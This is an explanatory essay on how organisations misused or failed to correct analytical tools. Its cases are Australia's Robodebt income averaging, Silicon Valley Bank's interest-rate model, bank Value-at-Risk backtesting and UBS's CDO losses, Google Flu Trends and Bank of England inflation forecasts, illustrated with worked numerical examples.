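In Australia, people on welfare benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depends on what they earned. The tax office has income figures for the whole year. Robodebt, which the government started as a pilot in early 2015, compared the two sets of figures to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Where it had no fortnightly figures that explained a difference, it used *income averaging*, which divides the annual income equally among the year's 26 fortnights.

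Suppose, with simplified rules, that the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of pay above $100. Someone is out of work for half the year and correctly receives the full benefit. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Her income for the year is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | First half of the year | Second half of the year |
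|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | $0 | $2,000 |
| Pay after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit received | $500 | $0 |
| Benefit due on actual pay | $500 | $0 |
| Benefit due on averaged pay | $50 | no claim |

Using her averaged pay, the government calculates that she was entitled to $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50 in each of the first 13 fortnights. It concludes that it overpaid her by $450 each time and asks her to repay 13 × $450 = $5,850, although she owes nothing.

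Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same every fortnight, but many people claim benefits because their earnings have changed. It can also err in the recipient's favour. Under the same rules, someone who earned an unreported $200 every second fortnight would average $100 a fortnight and appear to owe nothing. The government sends no demand for a debt that the calculation misses, so nearly all the errors that reached the public were in the government's favour.

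The Department of Human Services developed the scheme, and its internal proposal of June 2014 did not identify the law as an obstacle. *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an article in the Australian legal magazine LSJ, reports that lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised their colleagues that November that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The scheme had not yet sent its first demand, but there is no evidence that anyone passed this advice on at the time. The broadcaster SBS reported evidence from the later inquiry that the Department of Human Services never explicitly questioned the advice it had received on averaging.

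Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA. Recipients who appealed began to win. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous decisions in which the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging. Each decision bound the department only in that case, and the tribunal did not publish these decisions. The department could have appealed to the next tier, where a loss would have been public, but it generally accepted the decisions and kept using averaging on everyone else. In 2018 an outside law firm concluded in draft advice to the Department of Social Services that averaging was unlawful, but the department left the advice as a draft.

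Officials defended averaging as a long-standing practice. Staff had used it before, but in a limited range of cases and often after looking for better evidence, whereas Robodebt made it routine. The government also had a legitimate aim, because some people do understate their earnings and it is fair to recover what they owe. Neither point resolves the legal objection, and the long use of averaging may have made that objection harder to see, because people tend to assume that a practice unchallenged for years has been approved.

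Deanna Amato, a recipient supported by Victoria Legal Aid, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaging alone could not establish a debt. In November the government conceded Amato's case and announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging. By then it had recovered more than $750 million from nearly 400,000 people, according to SBS.

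The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, published its *Report* in July 2023. It found that averaging, as the scheme used it, neither produced accurate results nor complied with the law on calculating income. The *Report* also describes "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the lack of a legal basis from coming to light. In the preface, Commissioner Catherine Holmes writes of public servants going to great lengths to oblige ministers who wanted savings. That eagerness to oblige explains the scheme's persistence better than ignorance does, at least for the officials who had seen the legal advice.

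### Silicon Valley Bank's interest-rate model

Silicon Valley Bank's model of interest-rate risk was correct before the bank changed it. The bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and invested much of the money in long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. To measure its exposure, the bank calculated how much its *economic value of equity* (EVE) would fall if rates rose by, for example, one percentage point. EVE is the present value of what a bank owns minus the present value of what it owes.

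When interest rates rise, a bank's bonds lose value, but its low-interest deposits become more valuable because the bank would have to pay more to borrow elsewhere. The longer the bank expects customers to keep their deposits there, the larger this gain and the more of the bond loss it offsets.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of bonds and $90 billion of deposits, so its economic value of equity (EVE) is $10 billion. A one-point rise in interest rates cuts the value of the bonds by 4%, or $4 billion. If the bank assumes that deposits stay for a moderate time, the same rise might cut the present value of the deposits by 3%, or $2.7 billion. EVE then falls by $1.3 billion, or 13%. If the bank keeps the same bonds and customers but assumes that deposits stay longer, the present value of the deposits might fall by 4%, or $3.6 billion. EVE then falls by only $0.4 billion, or 4%.

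Silicon Valley Bank set 10% as the largest fall it would accept from a one-point rise in interest rates, according to a court filing by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits and took over the failed bank. The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, found in its April 2023 review that the bank had exceeded its long-term limits on and off since 2017. Romer's *Juice the Profits* quotes a Washington Post report in which two former employees describe an internal model that showed how badly higher rates could damage future earnings. The warning reached the board's risk committee. According to *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve review, there is no evidence that the full board knew of the breaches.

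In April 2022, with interest rates rising, Silicon Valley Bank changed its assumption about how long deposits would stay. bankregblog's *FDIC Lays Out a Case Against Former SVB Officers and Directors* quotes the FDIC's filing, which alleges that the assumed time rose from 5.5 to 12 years at the chief financial officer's insistence. The bank's economic value of equity (EVE) returned within its limits only briefly. The bank had also begun to remove contracts that protected it against rising rates, and customers were moving money out of accounts that paid no interest.

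The bank had some reason to change its assumption about how long depositors would stay. Every bank has to estimate this and would be careless never to revise the estimate, and this one had hired a consultant to study the question. But the Federal Reserve considered the new figure unsubstantiated. The bank had little historical data, most of its deposits were recent, and customers tend to move their money sooner when rates rise quickly. The bank also did no backtesting, so it had no record of past estimates to support the new one. As at JPMorgan, the people who had to meet a limit had obtained a measure that made it easier to meet.

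While the bank adjusted the model that produced unfavorable results, it trusted its forecasts of *net interest income*, the interest it earned minus the interest it paid. These forecasts indicated that higher rates would increase its profits, but net interest income fell. In November 2022, supervisors formally told the bank that the simulations were unreliable because they had predicted the wrong direction. Examiners had seen the EVE breaches in 2020, 2021 and 2022 without issuing a formal finding about them. They acted only when a forecast was visibly wrong, although the breaches had given them a reason to act at least two years earlier.

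A run by depositors exposed the problem in March 2023. Less than a year earlier, the bank had assumed that its deposits would stay for up to 12 years. On 8 March it announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected to lose over $100 billion more on 10 March, when regulators closed it. Together, the two sums equaled about 85% of its deposits.

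In 2026, Silicon Valley Bank's former parent company went to trial over its claim to $1.71 billion in deposits, arguing that regulators were using hindsight to criticize reasonable decisions (Sanneh, 2026, *SVB, FDIC begin trial over $1.7 billion in deposits*). It also blamed an "unprecedented" bank run. The former treasurer testified that no one had been seen doing anything that seemed to endanger the bank. But the former chief financial officer acknowledged sustained "excessive risks" under the bank's own definition (Law360, *Ex-SVB Exec Concedes 'Excessive Risks' As FDIC Trial Opens*). In August the judge found that the chief financial officer, the treasurer and others had acted negligently (Stempel, 2026, *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse*).

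The run was faster than anything on record, and a slower one might have given the bank time to raise money. The argument from hindsight is weaker, because the bank set the limits itself and exceeded them for most of the period from September 2020 to October 2022. Acting early would also have cost less. By April 2022 selling long-term bonds would already have meant taking losses, so the bank had missed its best opportunity by the time it changed the assumption. The FDIC is still suing 17 former executives and directors. They include a former chief risk officer whose lawyers say she gave sound advice before stepping down in April 2022, according to Claims Journal's *FDIC Sues 17 Former Silicon Valley Bank Executives, Directors Over Collapse* (2025).

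### Who had to prove the fault

In all four cases, the people who could have corrected the tool had something to lose by admitting it was wrong. The cases differ more in who suffered and who had to produce the proof.

| Case | Who bore the harm | Who had to prove the fault | Who would lose by admitting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg | Clients | Clients and colleagues without full access to the code | The chairman and part-owner, and the firm |
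| Horizon | Subpostmasters | Subpostmasters, each with the records of one branch | The Post Office, which had relied on Horizon in court, and Fujitsu |
| Robodebt | Welfare recipients | Recipients, often with payslips several years old | Ministers and departments that had promised savings |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Shareholders, the deposit insurer and customers | Supervisors, who kept collecting evidence | Executives with pay tied to short-term earnings |

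The burden of proof was heaviest for subpostmasters and welfare recipients. Subpostmasters' contracts made them responsible for certain losses, and the Post Office treated unexplained shortfalls as such losses. From 2000, English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. To challenge Horizon, a subpostmaster needed evidence about the software, which Fujitsu held. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, repeatedly asked the Post Office for help with his shortfalls. When it sued him for about £26,000, he represented himself. He lost in 2007, and the court ordered him to pay more than £300,000 in costs.

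Robodebt made recipients, rather than the government, responsible for proving what they had earned. Officials had previously asked employers for payroll records when they needed someone's earnings for a particular fortnight. Under the scheme, recipients had to find the records themselves or accept the average. Some of the later legal advice assumed that a recipient with a debt from averaging must have failed to report a change in income. The royal commission called this "an extraordinary assumption", according to Self-Employed Australia, a lobby group. The assumption allowed the department to treat the calculated debt as evidence of misconduct and base a penalty on it.

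This burden is unfair to individuals and also stops the organization from learning about the fault. If 500 people dispute the same calculation and each has to prove the case alone, most will pay or give up, and the organization will count those cases as confirmation that the tool was right. The few who win will look like exceptions. Only the organization can see all the disputes together, and it has little reason to examine them. The subpostmasters overcame this problem by suing as a group, and Amato by bringing a case that the government could not settle quietly one recipient at a time.

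Silicon Valley Bank's own shareholders suffered and its executives lost their jobs, which complicates the idea that organizations ignore faults because others bear the harm. But the harm came later than the benefit, and the Federal Reserve found that senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns and included no measure of risk. The burden of proof was also misplaced, because the bank could rely on its new assumption without first showing that it was right. Meanwhile, the Federal Reserve judged that supervisors had spent too long gathering evidence and seeking agreement before they acted.

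Organizations also receive many warnings that turn out to be mistaken, and inquiries rarely examine those. A manager who stopped using a tool after every complaint would get little done. But checking most of the warnings in these cases would have taken little effort. AXA Rosenberg could have rerun its portfolios with the conversion corrected. The Post Office could have asked Fujitsu for the error log whenever a subpostmaster disputed a shortfall, and Silicon Valley Bank could have compared its old estimates of deposit life with what its customers had done. Robodebt officials could have taken a few hundred people with known fortnightly earnings, averaged their incomes and counted the false debts before sending any letters.

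## Bank risk models compared with actual losses

Under a rule that international bank supervisors set in 1996, a bank whose losses exceed its Value-at-Risk (VaR) too often has to show that its model is sound, and it usually has to hold more capital until it does. Supervisors can apply this rule because VaR is a daily prediction that anyone with the trading results can check. Large banks began using VaR in the early 1990s, and few analytical tools in business have a longer record of predictions compared with outcomes. Many banks passed the test for years with models that failed badly in 2007, even though a simple count of the days when losses exceed VaR should expose a large error within weeks.

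### Counting exceptions

The test comes from the *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996), published by the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the major financial centres. Under the framework, a bank calculates its 99% value-at-risk (VaR) at the end of each trading day. This is the loss it expects to exceed on only 1 day in 100. The bank compares this figure with the next day's result, and a loss larger than the VaR counts as an exception. Every quarter, the bank counts its exceptions over the past 12 months, or about 250 trading days.

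A correct model should have 2.5 exceptions a year on average, but luck will push the number up or down. If the days are independent of one another, the chance of exactly k exceptions follows the binomial distribution:

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For no exceptions, the formula gives 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8.1%. For one exception, it gives 250 × 0.01 × 0.99²⁴⁹, or 20.5%. The chances for zero to four exceptions add up to 89.2%, so a correct model has five or more exceptions about 11% of the time.

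The committee divided the results into three zones. Up to four exceptions is green, and supervisors normally do nothing. Five to nine is yellow, and the bank has to explain the exceptions. Ten or more is red, and supervisors presume the model is faulty. The table shows how often models with errors of different sizes fall in each zone. Its second column assumes that trading results follow the normal distribution, or bell curve.

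| True exception rate | VaR too low by | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 0% | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 12% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 19% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 29% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |
| 12% | 50% | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

A VaR that is 12% too low doubles the exception rate, but the model still has a 44% chance of a green result. Moving the boundary doesn't solve this. If supervisors waited for seven exceptions, they would wrongly suspect a correct model only 1.4% of the time, but they would miss a model with twice the proper exception rate 76% of the time. Four years of data and a boundary at 15 exceptions would lower the two error rates to about 8% and 10%, but a faulty model could stay in use all that time.

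Exceptions also raise the bank's capital requirement, which is a multiple of VaR. The multiple rises from 3 in the green zone to 3.4 at five exceptions and 4 at ten. The committee chose these steps to roughly offset the understatement of VaR. A bank whose VaR is 12% too low can expect five exceptions a year, and 3.4 × 0.88 is almost exactly 3. The penalty is too small to offset large errors. A bank that reported half its proper VaR would be in the red zone and hold 4 × 0.5 = 2 times the proper VaR. A bank with a correct model would hold 3 times, so the first bank would hold a third less capital, at least until supervisors made it repair the model or stop using it.

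A bank can't tell from the number of exceptions alone what caused them. Possible causes listed by the committee include an overseas office reporting its positions incorrectly, a computer dividing by 250 instead of 225, and bad luck. The committee therefore advises banks to document every exception and to backtest individual trading units separately, which can help them find the cause of a problem.

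### How soon a halved VaR shows

Suppose a bank reports its 95% value at risk (VaR) at half the correct figure, roughly what happened at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. If daily results are normally distributed around zero, the correct VaR is a loss of 1.645 standard deviations. The halved figure is 0.82 standard deviations, and losses exceed that on 20.5% of days instead of 5%.

If its model reported half the correct VaR, the bank would expect eight exceptions in eight weeks (40 trading days) instead of two. A correct model has only about a 5% chance of producing five or more exceptions in that time, while the halved one has a 93% chance. Over the 259 days of JPMorgan Chase's 2025 backtest, a halved VaR would have produced about 53 exceptions instead of 12. These figures are approximate because real trading results include more extreme days than the bell curve allows for, but the error would still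 be easy to notice.

A cautious model can hide the same mistake. If the bank's VaR starts at twice the proper value, losses exceed it on only about 1 day in 2,000. A formula that halves this VaR raises the exception rate to the intended 5%, so the backtest looks better after the mistake. Someone comparing the two periods could still notice that exceptions had risen from almost none to about one a month. The Basel test would miss this because it compares the count with a fixed standard and penalizes a bank only for having too many exceptions.

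### Exceptions that come together

The binomial formula assumes that an exception today does not make one tomorrow any more likely. In real markets, volatile days tend to come in runs. A bank can absorb five exceptions spread over a year, but five in a week may force it to sell assets at poor prices. A run of exceptions also suggests that the model did not raise its estimate after the first.

In 1998 the economist Peter Christoffersen published what became a standard test for such clusters. It compares the exception rate on days that follow an exception with the rate on days that follow an ordinary day. Suppose that a bank with a 99% VaR has 10 exceptions in 1,000 days, exactly the right number, but 3 of them came the day after another exception. The rate is then 3 in 10, or 30%, after an exception, and 7 in 990, or 0.7%, after an ordinary day. The test measures how much better these two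 rates fit the data than a single rate of 1%:

LR = 2 × (ln L₂ − ln L₁)

L₁ is the probability of the observed sequence of days assuming a single exception rate, and L₂ is its probability assuming two. In this example, ln L₁ is −56.00 and ln L₂ is −47.75, so LR is 16.5. If exceptions were independent, LR would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so this model fails the test even though its total number of exceptions matches the expected number.

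The test compares each day only with the day before, so it can miss a bank that has an exception every third day for a month. A later version, by Christoffersen and Pelletier, uses the number of days between exceptions instead.

### Years of excessive caution

The early studies of banks' actual figures found that VaR was usually too high. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, examined the daily VaR and trading results of six large American banks, in most cases from January 1998 to March 2000. Adding up their figures for the six banks gives the following:

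| Period | Days, all banks together | Exceptions expected | Exceptions observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 1998 | 385 | 4 | 14 |
| All other months | 3,255 | 33 | 2 |

In those three months of 1998, Russia defaulted on its debt and a large American hedge fund nearly collapsed. The banks had almost no exceptions outside those months. Yet Christoffersen's test rejected independence at only two of the six banks. No bank had more than six exceptions, so the test had very little data.

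Some of the caution came from how banks made the comparison. Their trading results included fees, which are nearly always positive, while VaR covered only changes in the value of their positions. If a bank has a VaR of $10 million and earns $2 million a day in fees, an $11 million loss on its positions is recorded as a $9 million loss, which doesn't count as an exception. When Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's average profit from its results, the average exception rate rose to about 1%, but the exceptions became even more concentrated in the crisis months. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) later found that most banks were still validating their models on data that included fees and trading during the day, which could lead them to accept faulty models.

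Banks also added up the VaRs of separate trading units as if all would have their worst day together. For two independent units with a VaR of $10 million each, this gives $20 million, but the correct figure is about $14 million if results are normally distributed. Regulators required banks that calculated their total VaR from unit VaRs to use simple addition. Because supervisors penalized banks only when losses exceeded VaR too often, a bank with little confidence in its model had good reason to set its VaR high. The three most cautious banks in the sample had less experience with such models than the others.

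Berkowitz and O'Brien also built a simpler model for each bank. It used GARCH, a standard statistical method that estimates tomorrow's volatility from recent results, and had no information about what the bank owned. The banks' own models covered thousands of interest rates, exchange rates and prices. The simple models still came closer to the intended exception rate, with 43 exceptions where 36 were expected, and their VaRs were lower on average. During the 1998 crisis, they raised VaR by 80% to 250% at four of the five banks that had exceptions, while the banks' own VaRs changed by between −20% and +30%. Comparison with a simple second model thus showed that the banks' VaRs were too high in calm markets and too slow to react in turbulent ones.

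Canadian banks were even more cautious. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, collected 7,354 daily results for the six largest Canadian banks from 1999 to 2005. Correct models would have had 74 exceptions, but the banks had two. If the results were normally distributed, the banks' VaR was about 50% too high. A spreadsheet error that lowered such a VaR by a third would have brought the exception rate to almost exactly 1%.

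Tran, Gilder and Joseph, in *Value-at-Risk at Commercial Banks Before, During and After Financial Crisis*, also found that seven banks tended to overstate VaR between 2001 and 2014, a period that includes the crisis. A bank that overstates VaR holds more capital than it needs. Managers who see no exceptions for years also learn nothing about how their model behaves when markets change, and they may take the clean record as proof that it works.

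### The models fail in 2007

*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014), a study by two Federal Reserve economists, uses daily figures from five large American banks, in most cases from the early 2000s until after the worst of the financial crisis. It splits the data at June 2007, when the market for mortgage securities began to collapse. Before then, the banks' losses hardly ever exceeded their VaR, which was on average roughly twice the proper level, so no one would have noticed a formula that wrongly halved it.

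After June 2007, the exception rate was between 2.7% and 4% at three of the banks, and 5% and 10% at the other two. Yet over the full period, four of the five banks had a rate statistically consistent with 1%. Years of overstated risk had offset a period of seriously understated risk, so anyone who checked only the long-run average would have concluded that the models at those four banks worked. The same thing may have happened in a larger sample. In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng counted an average of 0.62 exceptions per quarter at 15 large global banks between 2002 and 2012, close to the 0.63 or so that a correct 99% model would produce.

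The banks' models reacted slowly because of the data they used. Most of the five banks used *historical simulation*, which applies past market movements to today's positions, and on average the five looked back about three years. Over three years, or 750 trading days, the 99% VaR is about the eighth-worst result. When a calm market turns violent, VaR therefore doesn't reach the size of the new extreme losses until there have been about eight of them. The banks also added new market data with an average delay of about a month. O'Brien and Szerszen found that the banks' VaRs rose over months, while most of the variation in their profits and losses occurred within a single quarter. GARCH models again had fewer exceptions, and these did not cluster, but the models still understated the risk and overreacted after single large losses.

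Some banks may also have wanted to report a low VaR. According to research summarized in CFA Institute (2018), banks with less equity capital had more exceptions later on, and banks already in the yellow zone understated risk more than those in the green zone, which had a clean record to protect. Models that adjust slowly to volatility could produce some of this pattern by themselves, because a bank usually enters the yellow zone in volatile weeks and more such weeks tend to follow. But weak banks did have an incentive to understate risk, because capital is most expensive for them and reporting a lower VaR reduces the amount they have to hold.

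### The mortgage positions missing from UBS's reports

UBS, the largest Swiss bank, wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, about half of it on *super senior* positions in collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO pools debts, in this case mostly securities backed by American mortgages, and pays its investors in a fixed order. Super senior investors are paid first and take losses last, so rating agencies gave these positions their top grade, AAA. UBS held $50 billion of them. It had bought $20.8 billion of these from other firms, according to the bank's report to shareholders, quoted in Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*.

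The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) explains why UBS's main internal risk reports left out these positions. The bank's risk staff relied on the AAA rating and treated the positions as "VaR neutral". The reports also showed risks only after subtracting hedges, and UBS counted some positions as fully hedged when it had bought protection against only the first 2% to 4% of losses. The reported risk on a $1 billion position with 4% protection would be zero. If the position lost 30% of its value, the protection would pay $40 million and UBS would lose the other $260 million.

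Unlike a slow VaR, this omission could not have shown up in a backtest beforehand, because super senior CDOs hardly lost money until the market collapsed. In mid-2007, UBS's VaR used only the previous five years of market data, which covered a long boom in American house prices. Its stress tests were supposed to make up for such gaps, but they also relied on historical statistics, and UBS had discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic.

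From early 2007, UBS's own analysts questioned whether models could value subprime mortgage securities at all, although even they did not expect losses on AAA securities. Internal auditors told the bank's risk committee that such positions could deteriorate suddenly. The committee ordered a closer look at the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that risk staff had recognized the danger and ignored it. Unlike the people at AXA Rosenberg and the Post Office who concealed faults they knew about, UBS managers seem to have believed their reports, and they were still adding super senior CDOs in the second quarter of 2007.

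In its first-quarter results for 2008, UBS said it had stopped including its American mortgage positions in VaR because VaR did not adequately measure the risk of assets that were hard to sell. Removing them cut its ten-day VaR from SFr665 million to SFr306 million, as Risk.net reported in *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*. Even with the mortgages removed, UBS's losses exceeded its daily VaR on 11 days that quarter. UBS (2008) then reported 11 more such days in the first half of the second quarter. A correct model would have produced about one over the whole four and a half months.

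UBS attributed the later exceptions to hedges that stopped working. Credit spreads had narrowed sharply, which normally benefits holders of debt, but assets that used to move together no longer did. UBS's model had not distinguished finely enough between the credit spreads on bonds, derivatives and indices. After the bank corrected this, the investment bank's ten-day VaR was SFr388 million at the end of June, up from SFr299 million three months earlier. Through the backtest, UBS had found a real fault in its model, but not the one that caused its largest losses. By then, the bank had written down $18.7 billion for 2007 and another $19 billion in the first quarter, according to Risk.net's *UBS report lists failures in risk management*.

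### Why other banks' models gave no warning

Agreement among banks before August 2007 was weak evidence that their risk models were right, because the models had a common input. Many firms relied on the same AAA ratings, and the rating agencies had not allowed for how suddenly defaults could wipe out a CDO's lower layers and reach the top one. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission wrote that nearly all other market participants had misjudged the same risks, and so had supervisors. A bank that compared its figures with a competitor's would probably have felt reassured.

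Some economists had also worried that banks' use of similar models would make a crisis worse. If VaR jumps at every bank on the same day, all of them exceed their limits and have to sell assets, which pushes prices down and raises VaR again. O'Brien and Szerszen found that the five banks' VaRs rose together during the crisis, but they doubt that this had such a strong effect, because the models adjusted over months instead of responding together to each shock. If so, the slow adjustment that caused the exceptions may also have reduced forced selling.

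### Critics and defenders of VaR

After the crisis, critics mainly complained that VaR had given little warning and that it does not measure the size of the losses beyond it. Risk.net's *Exceptions to the rule* added that exceptions had proved useless for predicting which banks would get into trouble. Defenders reply that people misread VaR as a worst case, when a bank should expect its losses to exceed a 99% VaR on two or three days a year.

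VaR is not defined as the largest possible loss, as its defenders point out, and managers who read it that way were at fault. But this answers only the complaint about the size of the losses. VaR specifies how often losses should exceed it, and during the crisis losses at the five American banks did so between 2.7 and 10 times as often as they should have. The definition also doesn't excuse UBS for leaving $50 billion of CDOs out of its main risk reports, because its managers could have understood VaR perfectly and still have had no idea how much they might lose on those positions.

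The objection that exceptions do not predict bank failures seems less serious, because a backtest checks a model of daily trading losses, and a bank can also fail because of bad loans or because its depositors leave, as Silicon Valley Bank's did. The evidence on whether VaR is useful at all in a crisis is mixed. At the three better-performing banks in O'Brien and Szerszen's sample, a higher VaR still tended to be followed by larger profits or losses the next day, even though the level of VaR was too low. The two banks with the most exceptions showed no significant relationship.

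### March 2020 and the move to expected shortfall

Exceptions clustered again in March 2020, when the pandemic caused markets to move far more than recent data implied. Under the usual rules, the affected banks would have needed more capital in the middle of the crisis. In April, the European Central Bank temporarily reduced another part of their requirement to compensate. The Basel Committee had allowed supervisors since 1996 to be lenient after a major shift in markets, because many exceptions might then have a single cause. The leniency was sensible as emergency policy but is more doubtful as a judgment on the models, because clusters of exceptions nearly always occur in unusual markets and are evidence that the models react too slowly to market changes.

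The Basel Committee has replaced VaR with *expected shortfall* as the basis for capital requirements. Expected shortfall is the average loss on the days when the loss exceeds VaR. Suppose a bank has a 95% VaR of $10 million, based on 100 past results. If the five larger losses are $11, $12, $13, $14 and $15 million, the expected shortfall is $13 million. If the largest is $95 million instead, VaR stays at $10 million but the expected shortfall rises to $29 million. A trader can therefore no longer make a position look safe by making its losses rare but enormous, as long as the data include at least one such loss.

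That condition is the main weakness of expected shortfall, because a calm period contains no such losses. The new rules therefore require banks to calibrate the measure to a period of market stress. Even so, an average of a few extreme days is hard to estimate. O'Brien and Szerszen calculated expected shortfall from the five banks' trading results using several statistical methods. Most of the methods produced similar estimates before the crisis, but the estimates differed more during it. The method the economists examined most closely understated the average crisis loss on days with an exception. Expected shortfall is also harder to backtest, because a supervisor has to judge the size of a few losses, not just count them.

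For this reason, supervisors still use VaR to check models whose capital requirement depends on expected shortfall. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in the version effective since January 2023, keeps the backtest and adds a *profit and loss attribution test*. The new test compares the daily result that the bank's full pricing systems calculate for a trading desk with the result that the risk model can account for. If the model leaves out something the desk holds, the two results will differ as soon as its price moves, even if the desk makes money that day. A backtest would detect the omission only after a loss large enough to exceed VaR.

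## Forecasting systems compared with what happened

A supervisor can judge a bank's 99% VaR model by counting exceptions, because a correct model has a known exception rate. But nobody knows in advance how large the errors of a good inflation forecast should be. Missing by two percentage points might be poor in a calm year but excellent during a war. Forecasters therefore compare their results with those of a *simple benchmark*, a basic rule that a more elaborate system ought to beat, such as assuming that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's.

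Meteorologists express the comparison as a *skill score*:

skill = 1 − (average error of the forecast ÷ average error of the benchmark)

If temperature forecasts miss by 1.5 degrees on average and the same-as-today rule misses by 3 degrees, the skill score is 1 − 1.5/3 = 0.5. A perfect forecast scores 1, one as accurate as the benchmark scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0. Like the average squared error, the score does not show whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low.

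### Google Flu Trends and the official figures it did not use

In 2008 Google began estimating what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. The official figures, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), arrive one or two weeks late, while Google could see at once what people were searching for. According to *Social media*, an article on tracking outbreaks, Google tested 50 million common queries against the CDC's past figures and kept the 45 that matched best. From the share of searches that used these queries, Q, it estimated the share of visits, P, with a linear model:

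ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = a + b × ln(Q ÷ (1 − Q))

When both shares are small and b is close to 1, doubling the number of flu searches roughly doubles the estimate, regardless of why people searched.

To build Google Flu Trends, Google compared 50 million search queries with only 1,152 official data points, so some queries were bound to fit by chance or because they also peaked in winter. Its engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball, for example. The model then missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which spread outside the usual season, and Google revised it.

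From August 2011 to September 2013, the revised model's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. At their worst, they were more than double the official figures. Alarming news stories may have prompted some healthy people to search. Google had also changed its search engine in ways that probably increased the searches the model counted as signs of flu. In 2011 it began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever.

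A forecast based only on older CDC figures and the time of year missed by 0.31 percentage points on average, while Google's estimates missed by 0.49. Google's skill against this benchmark was −0.56. A third model, which combined the search data with the older CDC figures and Google's recent errors, missed by 0.23 points, a skill of 0.25. The searches evidently contained useful information. Because Google's errors persisted from one week to the next, recent errors predicted the current one well.

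Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that critics were too harsh. The CDC's first flu figures are incomplete, and the agency revises them for weeks, so a fair test compares the accuracy of Google's estimates with the accuracy of those first figures. Google's average squared error was still 33 times that of the first figures in the winter of 2012–13, and 2.5 times when that winter is excluded. Kandula and Shaman then corrected each estimate using the previous three weeks of official and Google figures. This reduced the squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, and made the estimates more accurate than the CDC's first figures.

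This is a good defence of using search data, but not of how Google ran the service. The correction needed only weekly public figures, but Google revised its model only in 2009, 2013 and 2014, and the final version was not much better than the earlier ones. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015 without giving a reason.

### Weather forecasts and routine correction

Weather services make the kind of correction that Google did not. They compare their forecasts with measurements every day, and the major forecasting centres exchange a common set of accuracy scores. A weather model that treats a valley and the surrounding hills as one block of land may forecast nights in the valley 3 degrees too warm. Forecasters estimate this error from past forecasts and measurements at the same place and subtract it from the next forecast. The US National Weather Service has used such statistical corrections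 since the 1970s. The correction works even if nobody has found the fault in the model, as long as the fault stays the same.

AI weather models have had to pass the same tests. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which supplies forecasts to national weather services, began regularly running an AI model in February 2025. It runs this model alongside its older physics-based model and scores both against the same observations. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration introduced its own AI models in December 2025.

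A good average score can hide a systematic error. Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of two towns, with equal chances. A model that forecasts all the rain for one town is right half the time and wrong by 20 mm in both towns the other half, so its average squared error is 200. A model that forecasts 10 mm for each town is always wrong by 10 mm, so its average squared error is 100. The second model scores better even though it never forecasts heavy rain. AI models trained to minimize squared error tend to blur forecasts in this way. Forecasters can detect the problem by comparing how often a model predicts heavy rain with how often heavy rain falls.

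### The Bank of England's missed inflation

The Bank of England sets interest rates to keep inflation at 2%, and four times a year it publishes forecasts for the next three years. In August 2021 it expected inflation to peak at 4.0% at the end of that year and then return gradually to the target. Inflation instead reached 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast for that quarter.

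The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) attributes about half of this miss to energy prices, which rose sharply around the time of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Bank takes its assumptions about energy prices mainly from financial markets, and the gas price it assumed for the third quarter of 2022 was 77% too low. When staff later put the actual energy prices into the August 2021 forecast, predicted inflation rose by about 4 points. They used a model whose treatment of energy they had improved since 2021, so the exercise may make the forecasting system of the time look better than it was. Staff attribute about 3 more points to unexpectedly high prices for imported goods.

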